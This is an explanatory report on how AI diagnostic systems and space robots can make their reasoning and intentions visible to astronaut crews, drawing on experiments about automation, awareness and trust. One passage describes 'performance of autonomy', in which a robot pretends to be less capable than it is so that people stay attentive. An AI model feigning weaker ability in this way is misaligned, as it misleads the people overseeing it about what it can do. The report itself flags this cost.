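Suppose a language model helps run the carbon dioxide system, and the astronaut asks in the morning why Unit 1 shut down. The model replies, "Valve 3 stuck half open, and running the unit could have vented cabin air." This sounds reasonable, but the model produces it like any other text, by predicting what should come next, and that process doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the actual reason for the shutdown. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches how the system reached its answer.

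An ordinary program can log each command as it sends it, whether or not anyone later asks for an explanation. The log can then include sensor readings that show whether the equipment responded.

| Record | Example | What the crew can learn from it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command log | 02:10:14, close valve 3 | What the software ordered, and when | The valve may not have moved |
| Sensor record | 02:10:20, valve 3 half open | What the sensor measured | The sensor may be faulty |
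| Model's own account | "I closed the valve to keep air in the cabin" | A possible reason to check | The reason may have had no influence on the action |

The display should keep these records separate and label them. If a language model writes the morning summary, it could mix them together and make a guess about the cause seem as certain as the time of a command. A safer design would link each statement about an action to a log entry and mark the reasons as the model's own account. The model should also be unable to edit the log.

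An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. Suppose a diagnostic system identifies a kidney stone and gives two reasons, pain that spreads towards the groin and blood in the urine. The medical officer can ask the patient about the pain and test the urine. If both findings are present, they support the diagnosis even if the system didn't use them to reach it.

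An explanation that leaves out what led to a diagnosis does not help an astronaut predict what the model will do next time. Suppose the assistant explains a diagnosis of a kidney stone by listing the patient's symptoms, but the diagnosis depended on a note in the patient's file that a doctor had once suspected one. The next patient might have the same symptoms without the note and receive a different diagnosis. An astronaut who had read the first explanation would misunderstand how the assistant works, and might trust it in cases where it fails.

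Engineers can test before flight whether a system's explanations reflect how it reached a diagnosis by changing one input at a time. If removing a doctor's note changes the diagnosis but the stated reasons never mentioned the note, the explanation is unfaithful. They would need to repeat each run several times, because many language models' answers vary randomly and a single changed diagnosis could be due to chance.

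The offline version of CMO-DA could make such tests easier to repeat. Tarre reports that engineers package its models in *containers*, which include what each model needs to run the same way on different computers. This makes the system easier to audit because engineers can check exactly which model ran and how it was set up. The container does not show why the model produced its answer, but engineers on Earth could load the same container, enter the saved symptoms and change them one at a time.

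For equipment faults, designers could avoid much of the problem by having conventional fault software make the diagnosis from its table and using a language model only to put the result into plain words and answer questions about it. Engineers could then inspect the true reason for the diagnosis. The model might still distort the result, for example by turning "55%" into "probably", so the display should show the original diagnosis beside the model's version. This arrangement covers only the faults in the table. For a fault that nobody foresaw, the crew might have only the language model's suggestion, and would have to treat its reasons as a list of things to check before starting a repair.

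## How can a robot show astronauts what it is about to do?

A diagnosis can stay on the screen until an astronaut has time to read it, but she may have only seconds to respond to a moving robot. A free-flying robot two metres away, moving towards her at 0.4 metres a second, reaches her in five seconds, and she may be facing the other way with both hands inside an equipment rack.

Work outside the ship is harder still. *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration* (Luebbers, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which astronauts on Mars carry heavy or awkward equipment together with robots. Pressurised suits limit how far the astronauts can move and see, and a robot that moves unexpectedly could injure someone or damage a suit. An astronaut holding one end of a beam can't check a tablet to see where the robot at the other end is going.

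Weightlessness removes some cues that people rely on. A car usually travels in the direction it faces, but a free-flying robot can move sideways or upwards without turning. Even "moving left" is ambiguous. If two people face each other upright, one person's left is the other's right, but if one turns upside down, their lefts are on the same side.

A robot needs signals on its body, in the air around it or inside the astronaut's visor to convey its direction, target, mode and any fault. It also needs to separate routine signals from urgent ones. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, has one category for status information that keeps people aware without calling for action and another for alerts that direct a response.

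### Lights

People can read lights at a glance, and a robot can keep them on all the time. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (2015), Szafir, Mutlu and Fong tested four ways of lighting a small drone to show where it was about to fly. One design blinked on the side the drone would move towards, like a car's turn signal. Another lit the opposite side, like a jet's exhaust. A third showed a pair of eyes looking in the direction of travel. People watching the drone predicted its movements faster and more accurately with three of the four designs than with no lights.

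The turn signal and exhaust conventions put the light on opposite sides for the same movement. Either is easy to learn, but an astronaut used to one would read the other backwards, so all the robots on a ship should use the same one.

Colour is better for showing a robot's mode and faults than its direction, but NASA's alert system already assigns meanings to some colours. Flashing red means an emergency such as fire, so a robot with a jammed gripper should not flash red. An astronaut will also miss any light if she is looking elsewhere or if the robot's own body hides it from her.

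### Sound and speech

A robot can use sound to alert an astronaut who is looking the other way. A short tone before every movement would at least make her look up, provided she can hear it over the ventilation fans and it doesn't resemble one of the ship's alarms. Outside the spacecraft, where there is little or no air to carry sound, the tone would have to come through her suit radio.

Tones convey direction and target poorly, and speech is slow. "Moving aft to the airlock" takes about two seconds to say, and a robot moving at 0.4 metres a second travels 80 centimetres in that time, so it should finish the sentence before it moves. "Aft" is better than "left" because it is defined relative to the ship and means the same to everyone aboard, whichever way up they are.

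### Motion that gives away its goal

A robot can also signal its goal through the path it takes. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what people expect once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets people who don't know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict, because the most direct path may leave the goal unclear until late.

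Their approach assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal seems less likely if the robot's movement so far would be a detour on the way to it. In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to fetch one of two bags that hang two metres apart on a wall four metres ahead. The observer thinks both bags are equally likely at first, and every 10 centimetres of apparent detour halves how plausible a goal seems to her.

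| First metre of travel | Detour if the right bag is the goal | Detour if the left bag is the goal | Chance she gives the right bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right bag | 0 cm | 15 cm | 74% |
| Swinging out to the right first | 10 cm | 45 cm | 92% |

Flying 10 centimetres further makes the robot's goal much clearer while it still has three metres to go. But this depends on the observer knowing which goals are possible. If there were a third bag further to the right, the same swing could make her expect the wrong one. In a narrow module, the robot may also have no room to swing out.

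A year before their work on lights, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong studied how flying robots can show their intent through movement. In *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, they changed the robots' paths and speeds to resemble natural movement. Participants preferred the modified flight and felt safer near the robots. Feeling safer helps only if people also predict the robot's movements correctly, since otherwise they may let it come too close.

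### Drawing the path in the air

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world through a headset or visor. It can show a robot's whole route, including parts several turns away. Luebbers and colleagues propose using it during construction work to show astronauts why a robot makes its decisions. For distant robots, they suggest virtual reality, in which an operator previews the planned path and the software highlights possible problems.

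They did not test these ideas, but Walker, Hedayati, Lee and Szafir ran a relevant experiment on Earth, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, in 2018. Sixty people wore headsets and did manual work at several stations in a room they shared with a drone. They had to keep clear of it, so it helped to know where it would go next. A comparison group had only the drone's physical orientation to go by. The other four groups also saw one of these additions:

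- the planned route, drawn as lines and points
- an arrow that flew along the route ahead of the drone
- a large virtual eye in place of the drone, looking where it was going
- a small map with the drone's position

Several of the designs made people significantly more efficient than the orientation alone did. The other designs may have helped too, because groups of only about 12 people can be too small to reveal a difference.

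The drawn route was accurate because the researchers knew exactly where the drone would fly. On a spacecraft, the graphics would be only as accurate as the position data used to draw them, and a path drawn half a metre from the real one could lead an astronaut into the robot's way. The Shuttle crew whose display showed an old position for the station's arm had a similar problem.

| Channel | Direction and target | Mode and fault | Main weakness |
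|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Good for direction, poor for target | Good, if colours don't clash with alarms | She has to be looking |
| Tones | Poor | Good for a few distinct messages | Noise, and confusion with alarms |
| Speech | Good, using the ship's own directions | Good | Takes seconds |
| Legible motion | Good, if she knows the possible goals | Poor | Needs room, and starts only when the robot does |
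| Augmented reality | Best, including later turns | Good | Needs a headset and accurate positions |

A robot needs at least two ways to signal what it is about to do, because no single one can convey everything. For example, a tone could make the astronaut look up, and a light could then show her which way the robot will move.

### Robots aboard the space station

NASA's Astrobee robots are cubes about 30 centimetres wide that use fans to move around the station. Each has signal lights, a touch screen, a loudspeaker and a laser pointer. The pointer can mark a target with a spot of light, which indicates the target more directly than any of the channels above. An astronaut who sees the spot on the panel she is repairing knows at once that she and the robot are about to need the same space.

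CIMON, which Airbus and IBM built for the German space agency, is a floating ball with a simple face on a screen. It communicates mostly by speech, and can turn towards the person talking and nod. When the astronaut Alexander Gerst first tried it in November 2018, it played a song he liked, and he then had trouble getting it to stop talking about music. One session is weak evidence, but this looks like a small case of mode confusion. A face can show whom the robot is attending to, but not which mode its software is in, so it might have helped Gerst to see the mode named on the screen.

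Int-Ball 2 is a camera drone from the Japanese space agency JAXA. Controllers on the ground can fly it, so astronauts don't have to film their own work. An astronaut beside the drone can see it move but cannot see the pilot.

The same uncertainty can arise with larger robots. A photograph from NASA's Johnson Space Center in Grimm (2026, in *Reliable Robots*) shows a humanoid robot lifting a duffel bag while a man behind it, wearing a virtual-reality headset, apparently controls its movements. If he were in another room, someone standing next to the robot could not tell whether a person or software was moving it. She would need to know, because software might not understand a shouted warning as a person might. The robot therefore needs to show who or what is controlling it, as do the screens used to manage handovers.

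### How much should the robot do by itself?

The better a robot works without help, the less reason people have to watch it. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals about how much autonomy to give robots. The online interviews took place in November 2023 and lasted 30 minutes to an hour. One researcher coded the transcripts and grouped 30 initial codes into three themes. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024) is an earlier report on the same five interviews.

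The participants expected robots to become more autonomous but wanted people to keep supervising them. Not all of them trusted the supervisors, and one worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". Another described a system with an abort option meant to increase people's trust in it, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous.

That example suggests a robot should also signal whether it is safe to stop it now. If an arm lets go of a heavy bag in weightlessness, the bag keeps drifting. A robot that stops halfway through a hatch blocks the way out. A light or a line in the visor could distinguish "can stop here" from "needs four seconds to reach a safe position".

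Smith and colleagues also cite experiments in which deliberately lowering a system's autonomy increased people's situation awareness, in a space setting and with communication delays. They call this *performance of autonomy*. When a person's awareness is low, the system acts as though it were less capable than it is. A robot might ask "The blue bag or the white one?" when it already knows the answer, so that the astronaut looks up and thinks about what the robot is doing.

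This could work well a few times a day. But every question interrupts her, and if she concludes that the robot can't tell blue from white, she will trust it less than she should. A plain announcement, "Fetching the blue bag", would be more honest but easier to ignore.

The interviews are useful for ideas like these, but they are not evidence of which signals work. Most of the five people interviewed were engineers or managers, only one had worked as a spacecraft operator, and nobody observed people working beside a robot. Smith and colleagues recommend transparent and explainable robots but did not test any.

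### Robots that open hatches and fetch bags

NASA develops robots at iMETRO, a test facility at Johnson Space Center, to take over chores such as moving supplies inside spacecraft. According to NASA's *iMETRO (Integrated Mobile Evaluation Testbed for Robotics Operations) Facility*, integration difficulties and unknowns are slowing the robots' adoption for flight.

Some of the work there is easy to show to a crew. In one example from NASA (2025), a robot cleans a freezer seal by opening the freezer, picking up a wipe, wiping the seal, throwing the wipe away and closing the freezer. Engineers programmed these steps explicitly, so a display could list them and mark the current one, much as PRIDE does with procedures. In June 2026, NASA described a test in which an arm using software from the company PickNik recognised a spacecraft hatch, turned the latch, opened the door and moved cargo bags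 between the hatch and a bin.

The medical robot that NASA and Google are developing is at an earlier stage. *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept. TechRadar quotes Jim Kelly, a Google vice president, as saying that the robot had an 85% success rate in finding and moving a medical bag in the first laboratory trials. NASA declined to give TechRadar details of the project, so Google is the only source for the figure.

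How much the 85% success rate tells us also depends on the number of attempts. Seventeen successes in 20 would be consistent with a true rate from 62% to 97%, and 85 in 100 with a rate from 76% to 91%. Either way, the robot would fail often enough that its failure signals matter. An astronaut with severe back pain needs to know whether the robot is still looking for the bag, has given up, or has dropped it. If it has given up, she should send a crewmate, and if it has dropped the bag, the cabin now has a loose object in it.

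A factory trial suggests that raising such a figure may take a lot of work. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), Siemens engineers adapted a general-purpose robot model to pick a transparent bag from a cluttered pile and fit it into a box. They had to retrain and redeploy the model repeatedly for that one task, which would be hard for a crew near Mars to do.

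### When there is no plan to draw

The Siemens robot uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one that combines a model trained on images and text with an "action expert" that produces continuous movements. *Exploring the Future of Dexterous Robotics with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Evans) explains that robots can learn skills by imitating human demonstrations, without explicit knowledge of their surroundings or the physics involved. Nobody writes the steps, and the software may never compute a complete path, in which case an augmented-reality display would have no path to draw.

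What the crew can see therefore depends on how engineers combine learning with planning.

| How the robot moves | Example | What exists before it moves | What the crew can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed steps | Cleaning the freezer seal | The list of steps | Current and next step |
| Planned path, with learning to speed up the planner | Astrobee | The whole path | The path itself |
| Planning model above a learned movement model | Gemini Robotics | The next subtask | The subtask and a moment of movement |
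| Learned movement only | A model like π0 | The instruction | The goal, and the space the robot may enter |

Mobility Engineering's *Using AI to Control a Robot on the International Space Station* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers behind the Astrobee example were the first to show that machine-learning-based control can work aboard the station. Their planner refines a path in small steps, which is slow on a modest flight computer. The University Network's *AI Helps Free-Flying NASA Robot Navigate the Space Station* explains that the researchers trained a model on thousands of earlier paths to give the planner a better starting point. The planner still produces an explicit path, so the added speed doesn't reduce what the crew could see.

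The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics* describes a Google system in which a larger model updates its plan every 250 milliseconds and a smaller one sends 50 motor commands a second. A crew could read the current subtask, such as "grasping the handle", but not four plan updates a second, so the display should change only when the subtask does. Engineers would also have to check that the smaller model follows the plan, because otherwise the text might sound plausible but not match the robot's behaviour.

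If a robot's movements come only from a learned model, designers can still show its next movement. Some models generate about a second of motion at a time, which is 25 centimetres of path for an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second. That may be enough for an astronaut to keep a hand out of the way, but not to plan around.

To look further ahead, the ship could run the model many times in a simulator and draw the region where the arm usually goes. Even with a perfect simulator, if the arm stays out of the astronaut's workspace in all 100 of 100 runs, the true chance that it enters could be as high as 3%. The astronaut's own movements can also make the forecast wrong, because the model reacts to its camera images. When she reaches for a tool, the arm may do something it didn't do in any of the runs.

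A boundary is more dependable. Engineers can limit the space a robot's arm may enter and use software to stop the arm at the edge. Lights on the wall or lines in a visor can show the astronaut where that edge is. The astronaut only has to stay outside it and doesn't need to predict the arm's path.

The drawback is that the boundary can take up much of a small cabin. If an arm with a one-metre reach were mounted in the middle of a cabin two metres wide, its boundary could span the full width. Designers could shrink the boundary to suit each subtask, so that an arm working at a locker would take up only the space in front of the locker. Because the boundary would then move during the job, the robot should sound a tone and show the new line before the boundary grows, and wait if anyone is inside the new line.

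## Does showing more improve the crew's awareness, and what does it cost?

Every signal, diagnosis and progress bar on a spacecraft takes some of the crew's attention. Designers add them because they expect automation to make people less aware of what is happening, and more information to make up for that. Experiments only partly support these two expectations.

### Does automation lower awareness?

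An early test came close to the carbon dioxide example. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, had people look after the air in a simulated spacecraft while software helped them deal with faults. They compared three levels of help:

- **Low:** the software guided the person through a search for the fault.
- **Medium:** the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, which the person carried out.
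- **High:** the software diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery, but the person could veto it.

When the automated help worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, and rated their workload lower. In one trial out of ten in Lorenz's experiment, the help failed completely and people had to find the fault alone. The time they took to identify it rose more at the medium level of automation than at the high one, the opposite of what we would expect if handing over more work erodes awareness.

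The researchers attribute this to what people looked at while the automation still worked. At the high level of automation, they did not have to carry out the recovery, so they had time to examine the fault. Lorenz and colleagues add that this works only if the interface lets people find information quickly. It also depends on how people use the time they save, since an astronaut who spends it repairing a pump in another module will learn nothing about the air system.

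The crew's experience also matters. *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2019) studied 27 men at the China Astronaut Research and Training Center. Fifteen were graduate students who had never docked a spacecraft. The other 12 were four astronauts, five reserve astronauts and three astronaut trainers, each with at least 300 class hours of manual docking. In a simulator, the participants flew a capsule over the last 120 metres to a space laboratory. In some runs they controlled both its position and its orientation, and in others the software controlled the orientation.

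| Average score | Novices, manual | Novices, with automation | Experts, manual | Experts, with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Efficiency in time and fuel (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Self-rated awareness | 58.5 | 79.5 | 94.5 | 93.9 |

The novices improved on every measure. The experts became more efficient, and their small declines in accuracy and awareness were not significant. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that automation can be detrimental to highly experienced operators, but their data do not establish this. The experts had trained only on manual docking, so any real decline might disappear once they got used to the automation. The analysis also seems to treat each person's repeated runs as if different people had flown them, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

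The novices may have felt more aware simply because they had less to do. The automation never failed in this experiment, so nobody found out whether they could have taken over orientation control if it had.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect that the more of a task the software does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence for it is a meta-analysis by Onnasch (2013) and three colleagues, which pools the results of many experiments. They note that people sometimes rely too much on automation because it has worked well for a long time before its first failure. This is a particular concern for life support, which might run for a year without a serious fault.

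Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear power plant crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with varying amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. The researchers also found no sign of the expected fall in workload or of worse performance when the automation failed.

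Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was too weak to support that conclusion. Their objections included low statistical power and measurement problems. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* and kept their conclusion.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned the method behind the meta-analysis, which ranked the levels of automation in each experiment and then checked whether the results followed the same order. It counted two results as different only if the difference was statistically significant, and otherwise as tied. They doubted that such rankings support conclusions about the effects of automation. Ranks do not show how large an effect is, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference and record a tie.

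The nuclear study's low statistical power is a good reason to doubt that failures had no ill effect on the crews, but it does not explain why their awareness rose. The crews' main task, however, was to follow the procedures that the software was helping to carry out, whereas a crew near Mars would often be doing something else. The nuclear result and Lorenz's experiment are both evidence that people can stay aware while software does more of the work if they use the time they save to follow what it is doing, but neither shows what happens when people stop watching.

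According to slides on the website of NASA's engineering academy, the lumberjack effect is real, but transparency can reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits of automation. The slides include the question of whether this is a "free lunch". It may not be, because reading a display takes effort.

### An Army test of transparency

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured that effort at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. They asked 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, to do four desktop tasks at once: press a button when a light came on, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, hold a drifting circle on a target, and keep two leaking fuel tanks near a set level.

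Software could take over any of the tasks when it estimated that the pilot had too much to do, and hand them back when the pilot had too little. It did them about as well as a novice would. The researchers varied two features of it:

- **Transparency.** In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would take or return a task. It also let pilots adjust how the software made these decisions. In the opaque version, pilots saw only a row of switches for the four tasks.
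- **Handoff.** With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the pilot decided. With forced handoffs, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could not reverse it.

Each pilot did one ten-minute run with each of the four combinations. Vogl and colleagues combined ten indicators of workload, including ratings, pupil size, heart activity and task scores, and concluded that the transparent display raised workload (*p* = .002, η² = .35). The *p* value is well below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Eta squared (η²), a measure of effect size, means here that the display accounts for about 35% of the variation relevant to the comparison.

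Neither number shows the direction of the effect, which is in doubt. The table below uses the averages Vogl and colleagues published. They reversed the signs of the task scores for their analysis, and the table restores the original signs so that higher scores are better.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the run (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
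| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The researchers write that the transparent display made pilots worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights, the two individual measures on which the displays differed significantly. But the averages they report show that pilots did better on both with the transparent display, so a sign may be reversed in the table or in the interpretation. The pilots' workload ratings don't show which is correct, because they were almost the same with both displays (*p* = .765).

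The awareness results have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues conclude that pilots understood and predicted events better with the opaque display. The averages support this for understanding, mainly when handoffs were forced, but pilots predicted events much better with the transparent display. The experiment is good evidence that the extra panel affected the pilots, but the evidence that it harmed them overall is weak until the researchers resolve this contradiction.

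Voluntary handoffs had a clearer benefit. With both displays, pilots scored higher on understanding when handoffs were voluntary, and the overall effect on awareness was large (η² = .58). This may be partly because one question asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, and a pilot who has just flipped a switch is likely to remember it. The result is still useful to designers, because an astronaut who approves a change to the life-support system has at least noticed it.

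The transparent display had no significant effect on trust (*p* = .098), but the type of handoff did (*p* = .002). The evidence comes mainly from where pilots looked. They spent less time checking the fuel task after choosing to hand it over, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But the software was designed to score only about 80% on that task, and its reliability never changed, so pilots who looked less might have been trusting it appropriately or neglecting it.

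The four tasks are much more like a busy few minutes of docking or launch than a night of monitoring life support. The pilots had seconds to respond, whereas the astronaut with the stuck valve has hours. The extra panel also showed the software's estimate of how busy the pilot was, but not what was wrong with any equipment. Pilots could use the panel to adjust the software, so it gave them more to do as well as more to read.

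### When extra information saves work

Extra information on a display can replace mental work. For example, if two astronauts need the same treadmill, NASA's scheduling tool, Playbook, can grey out the times that would cause a conflict, so the person arranging the schedule doesn't have to compare the two astronauts' exercise times.

*Multidimensional usability assessment in spaceflight analog missions* (Shelat, Homer and colleagues) tested this feature, along with suggested fixes for conflicts, on 32 people in NASA's sealed HERA habitat. They lived in crews of four on simulated 45-day missions to Phobos, a moon of Mars. Only half of them had the visual aids.

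Those with the aids rated Playbook as more efficient (*p* = .033) and more dependable (*p* = .018). They also gave it a higher average usability score, 88 out of 100 compared with 82 from the others, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .090). The researchers made seven such comparisons, and none would be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Still, all seven favoured the aids. The results are encouraging, but they are ratings of the tool and do not show whether the crews made better schedules.

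Usability may also affect how much people trust a tool. In a separate experiment, reported in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski asked 31 people to use Playbook to schedule or reschedule 24 activities in each of nine trials. Their average trust rating was 5.9 out of 7. Trust correlated with all six aspects of usability, from 0.41 for how easy the tool was to learn to 0.69 for how attractive people found it (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It did not correlate significantly with people's general tendency to trust automation, their workload or their planning experience.

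Marquez and colleagues plausibly suggest that usability may play a large part in how people learn to trust such tools, but the correlations have other possible explanations. Participants filled in both questionnaires at the end, so someone who enjoyed the session may have given high marks on both. The questionnaires also overlap, since both include questions about whether the tool is dependable. Most participants had little planning experience, which makes it hard to detect an effect of experience.

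Playbook was reliable throughout the experiment, so trusting it was sensible. But if pleasant software does earn more trust, designers have reason to be careful, because an equally pleasant tool that was often wrong might be trusted just as much.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose a system diagnoses 100 faults, each with two possible causes, and gets 90 right. For each fault, the crew can accept the system's answer or choose the other cause, which is correct only when the system is wrong.

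Suppose Crew A accepts 95% of the system's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Crew B accepts 93% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and a third crew accepts everything. Suppose also that rejecting a right answer wastes one hour and accepting a wrong one wastes ten hours, perhaps because the crew takes apart a healthy machine.

| | Right answers accepted, of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | Correct decisions, of 100 | Hours wasted |
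|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 85.5 | 8 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| Crew B | 83.7 | 3 | 90.7 | 36.3 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Crew B accepts the system's advice least often and makes the most correct decisions. It might well score as the least trusting of the three on a questionnaire. Crew A checks the advice but rejects 4.5 right answers and catches only two wrong ones, so it makes fewer correct decisions than a crew that never checks.

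Crew B makes only 0.7 more correct decisions than the crew that accepts everything. If every mistake were equally harmful, that gain might not be worth the time spent reading explanations. Reading them becomes worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as in the last column. Designers should therefore provide the most explanation where a wrong action would be hard to undo.

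An explanation that makes a crew more trusting could make it more like Crew B or more like the crew that accepts everything. In the experiments with the Daphne assistant, people reported more trust when they received explanations, but we can't tell from this alone which crew they came to resemble.

### How good are the measures?

The Army researchers measured awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions with the displays hidden. This is one of the more objective methods, because researchers can compare each answer with what was happening. But the questions partly test memory. An astronaut may not remember the exact carbon dioxide level but still know where to find it quickly. The freeze also interrupts the task, and people who expect questions may study the displays more carefully than they normally would.

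Awareness scores also depend on which questions researchers ask. One of the Army questions about prediction was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. A pilot could answer it correctly without knowing what the automation would do next.

Researchers can also ask questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible, as in the experiment in which 27 people ran electronic procedures. This removes the memory problem but can create the awareness it is meant to measure. Someone who has forgotten about a heater will look at it when a researcher asks whether it is on. Questions also add work. Vogl and colleagues asked pilots for a workload rating every 30 seconds, or about 20 times in a ten-minute run.

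Self-ratings not only let confident but mistaken people score highly, but may also measure something other than awareness. Du and colleagues used the same questionnaire as the first Daphne experiment, which calculates awareness as follows:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The novices' awareness score rose by 21 points when they had automation, mostly because the task felt less demanding. About 12 of those points came from lower demand, 5 from having more attention available, and fewer than 4 from better understanding. The experts' understanding and available attention declined slightly, but their overall score barely changed because lower demand almost cancelled out those declines.

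Researchers have tried to estimate trust from bodily signals, which would avoid interrupting people. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people check a simulated system's reports of troop movements in satellite data. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing, sweating, brain activity and eye movements, and the computer logged their clicks. A statistical model used these data and background questionnaires to predict how much trust people would report.

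The model's predictions accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust in trials not used to train it. But those trials came from the same 12 people as the training data, so the result does not show that the model would work for anyone else. A Mars crew could in principle provide its own training data before launch, although few astronauts would want to work in an electrode cap for months. The model also learned from people's own ratings of their trust, so even a perfect version would only predict those ratings, not whether the trust was justified.

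Behaviour can also be ambiguous, although it seems more direct. Rindfuss and colleagues note that workload, fatigue and situation awareness affect where people look and what they click. An astronaut who stops checking the air system may trust it or may be tired.

Researchers do not agree on what trust in AI means, so two experiments can both report a rise in "trust" without having measured the same thing. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI. Twelve gave no definition of trust, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources. Twenty-four of the 33 relied only on self-reports.

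Finally, very few of the people in these experiments were astronauts. Du and colleagues tested four, the Army tested pilots, and HERA's volunteers only resemble astronauts. If Du and colleagues had tested only students, they could reasonably have concluded that automation makes docking much more accurate, but it didn't for the experts. Experiments with one or two dozen people can also miss effects that would matter in flight, and a single unusual person can change the average.

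### Showing more without overloading the crew

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning during demanding work and showing it when people ask. This is sensible, but their experiment did not test it, because pilots had the panel either all the time or not at all. The main weakness of detail on demand is that people ask only if they suspect something. In the example of the slow valve, the air stayed clean for three weeks while the software lengthened its cycle, so the unit looked healthy and nobody would have asked about it.

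A display that opens with a summary can reduce this risk if the summary includes departures from normal. "Carbon dioxide unit running" would be true throughout those three weeks, but "Running, cycle 20% longer than normal" gives the astronaut a reason to look further and takes another second to read. The summary should also include anything that could change what the crew does next, such as the time by which a backup must start.

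Another proposal is to adjust the display to the crew's workload, showing less detail when they are busy. In the Army experiment, the software could estimate workload because the researchers had calculated it in advance for all 192 combinations of tasks, and the software had a script of upcoming events. A real spacecraft has no such script. A crew is also likely to be busiest when something has gone wrong, so a display that hides reasons at busy times could hide them when they matter most. And if the layout changes by itself, the crew has another automated system to keep track of.

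Setting the level of detail by mission phase would be simpler. A docking display could show only the current mode, the next action and how to take over, while a life-support display during a quiet week could show much more. The crew would know which version to expect and could practise with both.

Training can reduce the time crews spend reading displays, because people find information faster in a layout they know well. It also affects how well a crew handles an automation failure. Du and colleagues warn that automation might let less-trained astronauts dock well even if they lack the manual skill to recover when it fails. But a crew that trains only with working automation will learn to expect it to work.

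Regular drills during the flight could address both problems. In an onboard simulator separate from the real controls, the software could sometimes fail or give a wrong diagnosis, and the crew would have to notice and respond. The drills would keep manual skills fresh and record how often each person accepted good and bad advice. They would take time from other work, and a few drills a month would give only a rough estimate of how often each person accepts such advice. The simulated errors would also have to resemble real ones, or the crew would learn to spot only the errors the designers had thought of.
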